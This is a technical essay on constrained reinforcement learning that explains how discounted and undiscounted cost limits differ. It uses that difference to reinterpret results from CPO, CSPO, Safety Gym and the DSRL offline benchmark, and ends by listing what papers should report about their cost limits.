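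The share of safe episodes is not enough on its own because it doesn't measure how far the other episodes exceed the limit. In one run on a version of PointGoal1 with two hazards, 94 per cent of episodes stayed within the limit, but the worst 10 per cent had an average cost of 116.

Tightening the cost limit sometimes prevents high-cost test episodes. When Tetteh and Fleming trained SAC-Lagrangian on a running robot with a limit of 10 instead of 25, the worst 10 per cent of test episodes had no cost, though they used only one seed. On PointGoal1, they tested four stronger kinds of constraint, including one that adds the remaining budget to the state. As they tightened the constraints, the return fell towards zero, while the cost of the worst 10 per cent of episodes stayed above about 130.

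Tetteh and Fleming train on discounted targets and evaluate undiscounted totals, but they neither vary the discount factor nor report the discounted cost of the test episodes, so their study does not show whether discounting caused the policies to exceed the cost limits. If TRPO-Lagrangian's violations on PointGoal1 were spread evenly over the episode, its discounted cost would be about 4.7, which also exceeds the converted limit of 2.5. For a different algorithm, they plot how cost builds up within an episode, and in the worst navigation episodes violations occur over much of the episode. This does not look like the late-violation problem, but it does not rule out that problem for the five standard algorithms.

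### Other reasons for a broken limit

A cost critic can underestimate the future cost of the actions a policy learns to take. When a policy exceeds its cost limit, training pushes it towards actions with low predicted cost, and some of those predictions are low only by chance. If ten actions each have a true future cost of 2.5 and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the lowest of the ten predictions will average about 1.7.

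*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this bias by comparing the critic's predictions for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes. The critics of both CPO and a PID-Lagrangian method consistently predicted too little cost. To correct this, Gao and colleagues store unsafe states and add an extra cost to states that resemble them, which they report greatly reduces violations. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes the poor safety of most off-policy methods to the same bias.

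Gao and colleagues discount both the predicted and the recorded cost, so their check separates critic bias from the discount gap. If the critic predicts 2.4 from the start of the episode and the recorded discounted cost is 6.0, the critic is wrong. If both are 2.4 and the undiscounted episode cost is 80, the critic is right and the difference comes from discounting. The policy should sample its actions during this check, because the critic learned to predict the cost of the policy that explores.

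Exploration noise can push a robot into a hazard that the deterministic policy would just miss. It can also knock the robot away from a hazard that the deterministic policy would drive straight through. The tester can run the frozen policy on the same layouts with sampled actions and with deterministic ones. If the mean episode cost is 25 with sampled actions and 40 with deterministic ones, the switch to deterministic actions accounts for the extra 15.

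*Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies algorithms that train with noise and switch it off at the end. Under its assumptions, the paper derives how much training data is enough to guarantee that the resulting deterministic policy is optimal and meets the constraints. This guarantee does not cover practical runs with neural networks.

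If the multiplier λ overshoots and oscillates, the policy alternates between too risky and too cautious, and the final policy depends on when training stops. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this instability a broadly recognised problem even for methods with a single multiplier. In *SaFormer*'s experiments, it kept the BCQ-Lagrangian baseline from reliably meeting its limits. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats the multiplier update as a control loop and reports that a controller that estimates and cancels disturbances reduces the oscillation.

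A tester can detect oscillation by evaluating the last 20 saved versions of the policy instead of only the final one. If their episode costs swing between 5 and 45 and average about 25, the multiplier is the problem. A discount gap usually keeps the cost above the limit from one version to the next.

Tetteh and Fleming saw something similar in a single run with a four-legged robot and an adaptive multiplier. The logged training return was 2,715 about two thirds of the way through, but the final deterministic policy had a return of −628. The drop could be an oscillation, but the two figures also differ in exploration noise and amount of training. They then used fixed multipliers for their own method.

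**Too little training**

On-policy algorithms in the OmniSafe benchmark trained for ten million steps, ten times as many as in Tetteh and Fleming's runs. The table compares the PointGoal1 results, both with a cost limit of 25.

| Algorithm | Return after 1 million steps (Tetteh and Fleming) | Mean cost | Return after 10 million steps (OmniSafe) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 18.5 | 23.0 ± 8.5 |
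| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 13.0 | 25.8 ± 35.0 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 15.0 | 33.7 ± 42.2 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 20.5 | 28.8 ± 7.8 |

TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit after the longer training, but its return was lower. In OmniSafe's tests, plain TRPO, which has no cost constraint, finished with a return of 27.2 and a mean cost of 45.9. Tetteh and Fleming's TRPO-Lagrangian policies had similar results, so the constraint had apparently had little effect by the time their training stopped. With OmniSafe's default of 20,000 steps per update, a million steps would update the multiplier only 50 times.

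The two sets of results may also differ in software versions, settings and test episodes, so training time may not explain the whole difference. CPO's cost rose from below the limit to slightly above it in the longer runs. The only reliable check is to continue the same run and see whether the episode cost is still falling.

### An experiment that changes only the discounting

The closest published comparison is in *SaFormer*, which tested the same methods at cost discount factors of 0.99 and 1. But its undiscounted limits were easier to meet, so the experiment changed both the discount factor and how strict the constraint was.

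A cleaner experiment would run one program with the same seeds and change only γ_c and the limit converted for it. It needs one task where the robot can be unsafe at any time and tends to violate the constraint at a steady rate. It also needs the earlier task, with 600 steps of clear floor before the first hazard, which lies on the fastest route. For an algorithm that limits the recorded discounted cost from the first step, perfect training should produce the following episode costs.

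| Cost discount factor | Converted limit | Steady task | Task with late hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.50 | 25 | up to 400 |
| 0.999 | 15.81 | 25 | about 35 |
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The middle row assumes that the late violations are spread evenly over the last 400 steps. If discounting causes the policy to exceed the cost limit, raising γ_c should sharply reduce the cost in the task with late hazards and leave it almost unchanged in the steady one. If the policy exceeds the limit by the same margin in every cell, something else is the cause. If raising γ_c worsens the results in both tasks, the critic is probably less accurate when it has to predict further ahead, which the comparison with recorded discounted cost can confirm.

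Several other settings need attention if the comparison is to be fair:

- The reward discount factor has to stay at 0.99, so the code must have a separate factor for cost.
- A higher γ_c makes the critic's outputs larger. Training it on cost multiplied by 1 − γ_c keeps them between 0 and 1, and the code can scale the predictions back up before using them.
- A policy that exceeds its limit by 40 per cent is over by 1.0 at a limit of 2.5 and by 6.3 at a limit of 15.81. Dividing the excess by the limit stops the multiplier from rising six times as fast in the second case.
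- Every version should get the number of steps left as an input, because the critic needs it at γ_c = 1 and the network should stay the same.

Using the same seeds helps more in testing than in training, because training runs diverge after the first update. In testing, every policy can be run on the same 100 layouts. Tetteh and Fleming do this by giving each test episode its own fixed seed.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the expected difference. If OmniSafe's spread of 8.5 for TRPO-Lagrangian is typical of the variation between runs, the difference between two settings has a standard error of about 5.3 with five runs per setting and 3.8 with ten. Five runs are enough to detect a drop from 400 to 35, but showing that the steady task does not change requires more.

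An algorithm that updates its multiplier from the measured episode cost needs a different version of the experiment. The limit stays at 25 in every run, and the cost should settle near 25 at any discount factor. The reward may change, because a critic with a short horizon makes the robot avoid the wrong risks. The task should therefore include a choice like the corridor that leads to violations 300 steps later, and the measures to compare are the final return, the value at which λ settles, and how often the robot enters the corridor.

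## What published results do and do not show

Readers of a paper rarely have the cost at every step, so they cannot run most of the tests described above. They can still check which cost the theorem uses, which one the training code constrains, and which one the results table reports. A claim about one of these applies to another only if both use the same cost.

In their theory, Vignola and colleagues limit the expected undiscounted cost over a fixed number of steps, and their plots show estimates of the same cost from separate test episodes. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during training keeps this expected cost within the limit.

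SL-SAC (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) uses a critic that predicts a distribution of discounted future costs, and it adjusts its multiplier using the average cost of the worst recent episodes. The paper's tables report mean episode cost, so a low value there does not show that the constraint on the worst episodes worked.

### What a CPO-type guarantee covers

Achiam and colleagues claim "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" for CPO. The theorem behind this claim is

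J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- J_C is the expected discounted cost of the policy, over an infinite horizon.
- d is the limit on that discounted cost.
- δ is the KL limit, the largest average KL divergence from the old policy that an update may produce.
- γ is the discount factor, which CPO uses for both reward and cost.
- ε measures how much the new policy's actions can change the expected cost in a single state. For each state, take the average of the old policy's cost advantages over the new policy's actions. ε is the largest absolute value of this average in any state.

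Each update keeps the predicted discounted cost within d, but the prediction uses the states the old policy visits. The new policy visits somewhat different states, and the extra term bounds the resulting error. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from summing the errors over the effective horizon. The other appears because changing an action changes which states the robot visits for many steps afterwards.

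With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the extra term in the theorem's bound is 0.1414 × 0.99 × 10,000 × ε, or about 1,400ε. Suppose the limit is 2.5 and in one state the robot can either take a shortcut or go around. The shortcut has a discounted cost 2 higher, and the new policy takes it 3.5 percentage points more often than the old one. Then ε is at least 0.07, so the bound is at least 2.5 + 98 = 100.5, which is uninformative because a discounted cost at γ = 0.99 cannot exceed 100.

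The robot may almost never reach the state with the largest ε. ε also depends on the new policy, so nobody can know it before the update.

Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees the new policy stays within the limit. It adds a penalty to the predicted cost that grows with the square root of the KL divergence. In the example above, this penalty is about 980 times that square root. If the old policy's cost is 1 below its limit, the KL divergence has to stay below about one millionth, which is one ten-thousandth of the usual 0.01. They used the trust region instead because this update's steps might be too small.

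The bound also assumes that the algorithm knows the old policy's cost and advantages exactly. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), which extends CPO's analysis to another kind of constraint, acknowledges that its bounds, like CPO's, leave out estimation error. It also notes that its bounds loosen as the cost discount factor approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Finally, CPO's bound does not cover the recovery steps that the algorithm takes when no policy in the trust region satisfies the constraint.

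CPO did much better in experiments than this worst case. On the simplest robot, its cost followed the limit almost exactly. Achiam and colleagues mostly plotted the cost with the added safety margin, because the algorithm constrained that quantity, and checked the original cost in a separate comparison. These results are evidence that CPO works on those tasks, but they don't strengthen the theorem.

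Even if the extra term were zero, the theorem would not usefully bound episode cost, because a policy with a discounted cost of 2.5 can still commit 633 violations in 1,000 steps. A dashed line at 25 on a plot of episode cost marks a limit on a different quantity from the one in the theorem. Public CPO code compares the measured episode cost with 25, so in plots made with that code the line matches the limit used in training, but the theorem does not apply to that algorithm.

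### A discounted problem with a plot of episode cost

In *CSPO*, a current example, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon limit the discounted cost over an infinite horizon to d. They extend a Lagrangian method with a correction that pushes the policy back towards the limit whenever the policy exceeds it, and they prove that this correction doesn't change the solutions of the constrained problem. In the experiments, they use the same letter but define a violation as the average episode cost minus d. The training curves show a dashed line at 25.

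The appendix lists a discount factor of 0.99 for every method but gives no rule for converting the limit. According to its implementation notes, the algorithm estimates J_c − d from recorded episodes, but it is unclear whether the estimate is discounted. J_c is the discounted cost in the formulas, so the limit, read literally, would allow 250 violations per episode for a robot with a steady cost rate.

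The results rule out the literal reading, in which the limit of 25 applies to the discounted cost. CSPO's episode cost ended between 23.4 and 24.5 on five of the nine tasks, including the speed-limit task for a four-legged robot, where a discounted limit of 25 would have allowed an episode cost of about 250. The multiplier therefore almost certainly follows the undiscounted episode cost, as it does in the other Lagrangian methods in OmniSafe, the library used for the experiments.

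If so, the experiments support the claim that CSPO kept the mean episode cost close to 25. The proof that the solutions are unchanged concerns a different problem, in which the limit is on discounted cost.

The correction also mixes two scales, because it multiplies the average cost advantage by 100, while a limit on episode cost requires a factor of about 1,000. At an episode cost of 35, the correction therefore targets a cost reduction about ten times larger than necessary. This affects how strongly the algorithm tries to reduce cost while the policy is over the limit, but not the cost at which the multiplier settles.

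CSPO's main table gives the interquartile mean of the return and cost over the last 100 epochs of training. This mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the values, so a few very high costs may not affect it. It also covers policies that were still changing, not a single frozen policy.

*TRC* (2023) writes CPO's constraint differently, as a limit of d/(1 − γ) on discounted cost, so d is a cost per step. For 25 violations in 1,000 steps, d is 0.025 and the discounted limit at γ = 0.99 is 2.5, the same as the uniform-cost rule gives. A user who entered 25 for d would get a discounted limit of 2,500, which no policy could exceed.

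### Safety Gym's results by algorithm

Ray and colleagues compared algorithms on 18 Safety Gym environments with a limit of 25 on episode cost. They report a normalised violation, which is how far a policy's episode cost exceeds 25, divided by how far unconstrained PPO's exceeds it in the same environment. A policy within the limit scores 0. If PPO's cost is 75, a policy with a cost of 50 scores 0.5.

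The table shows averages over three training runs per environment. Returns are also relative to PPO, which scores 1 on every measure.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation, all 18 | Point robot | Car robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 0.975 | 0.909 | 1.513 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 |
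| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 |

CPO's excess over the limit was more than half that of unconstrained PPO, while both Lagrangian methods nearly met the limit. Ray and colleagues infer that approximation errors kept CPO from satisfying the constraints, and that the environments they tested are harder than those in the original CPO paper. They left out the original algorithm's learned safety margin and caution that their hand-tuned settings may not show any algorithm at its best.

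These results do not test the explanation. CPO's theory uses discounted cost and the evaluation uses episode cost, so the difference in criterion could also have contributed. If the code had compared unconverted discounted cost with 25, the constraint would have been slack on most of these tasks, because even the unconstrained policies had fewer than 250 violations per episode. CPO would then have behaved much like TRPO, but its violation was only about half of TRPO's, so a missing conversion is an unlikely explanation. A correctly converted discounted limit could still have allowed violations late in an episode.

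Three measurements would separate the possible causes:

- **The cost that the code compares with the limit.** If it is the episode cost, the gap between the two sums cannot explain CPO's violations.
- **The discounted cost and the episode cost of each final policy, from the same test episodes.** If the discounted cost meets its limit and the episode cost does not, the criterion is at fault.
- **The predicted and the actual change in cost after each update.** If these differ widely, approximation error is a good explanation, but a wrong scale in the code would have a similar effect.

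CPO also did better in a later implementation. CSPO's experiments used OmniSafe and trained for ten million steps, as Ray and colleagues did in their Point and Car runs. In these experiments, CPO's episode costs on four navigation tasks were 25.0, 26.9, 27.4 and 33.3. The two benchmarks' environments differ somewhat, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that the large violations in Safety Gym are partly a result of one implementation and its settings, and not a general property of CPO.

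### One score for methods that learn different things

The same question arises when methods learn from recordings without running the robot. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced DSRL, the standard benchmark for this setting. It scores safety by normalised cost:

normalised cost = (cost of the policy + a small constant) / (cost limit + the same constant)

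The constant only prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. The policy's cost is the undiscounted episode total, and a policy counts as safe if its average normalised cost is at most 1. This measure differs from Safety Gym's, although both are called "normalised". With a limit of 25 and a PPO cost of 75, a policy with a cost of 30 has a normalised cost of 1.2 and a normalised violation, which is Safety Gym's measure, of 0.1.

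Methods that are compared with each other may have learned quite different things. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), for example, compares four kinds of method in one table: one with a deliberately pessimistic cost critic, a sequence model that takes cost information as input, one that learns how often a policy visits each state, and plain imitation of the recorded data.

The method in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (2024) learns which states are feasible, meaning that a policy can stay safe from there on. It labels every safe state −1 and every unsafe state with a positive constant. These labels do not depend on the benchmark's cost limit, so a score of 0.9 is not evidence that the method can follow a given limit. It is also not evidence that the method keeps the robot out of unsafe states, because with a limit of 20, that score means an average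 cost of 18 per episode.

*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) handles the difference between training and evaluation well. Its method, FOCAL, trains on the feasibility of single states, but the paper states that its results show safety under DSRL's average-cost criterion and do not show that the constraint holds in every state.

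A high normalised cost is just as hard to interpret. A baseline that compares its cost critic's estimate with an unconverted limit of 20 can end up with a normalised cost of 10, and a reader of the table could blame the algorithm when the real cause is the wrong limit. To identify the cause, someone would have to check how the baseline's code uses the limit and retrain the baseline with the converted value of 2. If the normalised cost then falls to about 1, the missing conversion was the cause, but if it stays high, the cause may be the critic or the recordings.

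Scores also depend on the choice of limits. According to *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DSRL averages results over limits of 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium, and over 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and the driving simulator MetaDrive. An algorithm with an episode cost of 30 at every limit would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 on the Safety-Gymnasium limits. Its average would be 0.875, which counts as safe even though it exceeded the strictest limit by 50%.

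FOCAL's evaluation uses a single, stricter limit for each benchmark, 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. An episode cost of 15 scores 1.5 against a limit of 10 but 0.75 against a limit of 20, so scores from papers with different limits are not directly comparable.

FOCAL's results average three training runs with 20 test episodes each, too few to judge a policy whose cost comes mostly from rare bad episodes.

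### Inferences that fail

The table shows why four common conclusions about one measure of cost don't follow from knowing only the other. It uses the running example, which has a limit of 25 on episode cost and 2.5 on discounted cost.

| Conclusion | From discounted cost to episode cost | From episode cost to discounted cost |
|---|---|---|
| The policy meets its limit | Late violations weigh almost nothing, so up to 633 can fit within the limit | Three violations at the start already exceed 2.5 |
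| Algorithm A is safer than algorithm B | A may have fewer early violations but many more late ones | A may have fewer violations in total, but earlier ones |
| Safety costs little return | If hazards come late, the discounted limit hardly restricts the robot, but the episode limit would | If hazards come early, the discounted limit is much stricter and costs more return |
| The policy stays safe in longer episodes | Everything after step 1,000 adds at most 0.004 to discounted cost, but can add 1 per step to episode cost | The total covers only the first 1,000 steps, and the policy may commit many violations just after them |

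Rankings can change easily because a benchmark usually counts a method as either meeting the cost limit or failing it. On the CarGoal task in CSPO's experiments, PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return, 27.70, but its mean cost of 26.8 exceeded the limit. CSPO ranks first because it met the limit, with a return of 27.11 and a cost of 24.0. If CSPO's violations had been spread evenly over the first half of the episode and PPO-Lagrangian's over the second half, their discounted costs would be about 4.8 and 0.03, and only PPO-Lagrangian would meet the discounted limit.

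This ranking is uncertain even without discounting, because the interval around PPO-Lagrangian's cost (±2.0) includes the limit. Rankings are also unreliable when the baselines' settings differ in other ways, as they did in ACPO's and *SaFormer*'s comparisons.

In Safety Gym, TRPO-Lagrangian earned about 70 per cent less return than TRPO, and CPO only about 28 per cent less. However, CPO's policies were much less safe than TRPO-Lagrangian's, so these figures do not show that CPO gives up less return for the same level of safety. Comparing how much return algorithms give up to meet a limit requires policies that have the same cost on the same measure.

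When the episode cost is far below the limit of 25, a low return is not evidence that meeting that limit requires giving up much return, because the code may have enforced a stricter limit.

### Inferences that hold

Some conclusions do carry over, provided that costs are never negative:

- **Zero cost under one measure means zero under the other.** *SB-TRPO* (2025) uses this to turn the requirement that a robot never enters an unsafe state into a discounted constraint with a limit of 0. Exact zero matters, though. At a discount factor of 0.99, violations on all of the last 76 steps of a 1,000-step episode add up to just under 0.005, which rounds to 0.00.
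- **A discounted cost above 25 means an episode cost above 25**, because discounting can only lower the sum.
- **A low discounted cost limits early violations.** At 0.99, every violation in the first 230 steps has a weight of at least 0.1. A policy with a discounted cost of 2.5 therefore has at most 25 violations on average in those steps.
- **An episode limit also holds for a shorter run.** Cutting an episode off at step 500 cannot raise its cost, so a policy that meets a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps also meets it over the first 500. The policy must behave the same way in the shorter run, which it may not if it observes how many steps remain.
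- **Episode costs from the same test are comparable.** If two policies ran on the same task under the same conditions, the one with the lower mean episode cost committed fewer violations in that test, whatever their training constrained. The comparison does not show which training method follows a limit better.
- **A level cost profile makes the two limits interchangeable.** A paper that reports violations at a steady rate throughout the episode gives the reader enough information to convert one cost into the other.

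### What a paper should state

Most of the uncertainty in these examples would disappear if papers gave five pieces of information:

1. **The cost discount factor**, separately from the reward discount factor. If the method uses GAE, its second parameter belongs here too.
2. **The cost limit and its kind**, which can be mean episode cost, discounted cost from the first step, the average output of a critic or cost per step.
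3. **Any conversion**, with the formula and the converted value. If there was none, the paper should say so.
4. **The episode length**, and whether episodes can end early. For a method that uses a critic's output as its constraint, the paper should also explain how the code treats the time limit.
5. **The quantity that drives the multiplier**, or the quantity that the algorithm compares with the limit if it has no multiplier.

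For an on-policy Lagrangian method in the running example, a short paragraph is enough: "The reward and cost critics use a discount factor of 0.99 and GAE with a parameter of 0.95. The limit of 25 applies to the mean undiscounted cost of an episode, so we did not convert it. Every episode lasts 1,000 steps. After each batch, we update the multiplier using the mean undiscounted cost of its 20 episodes."
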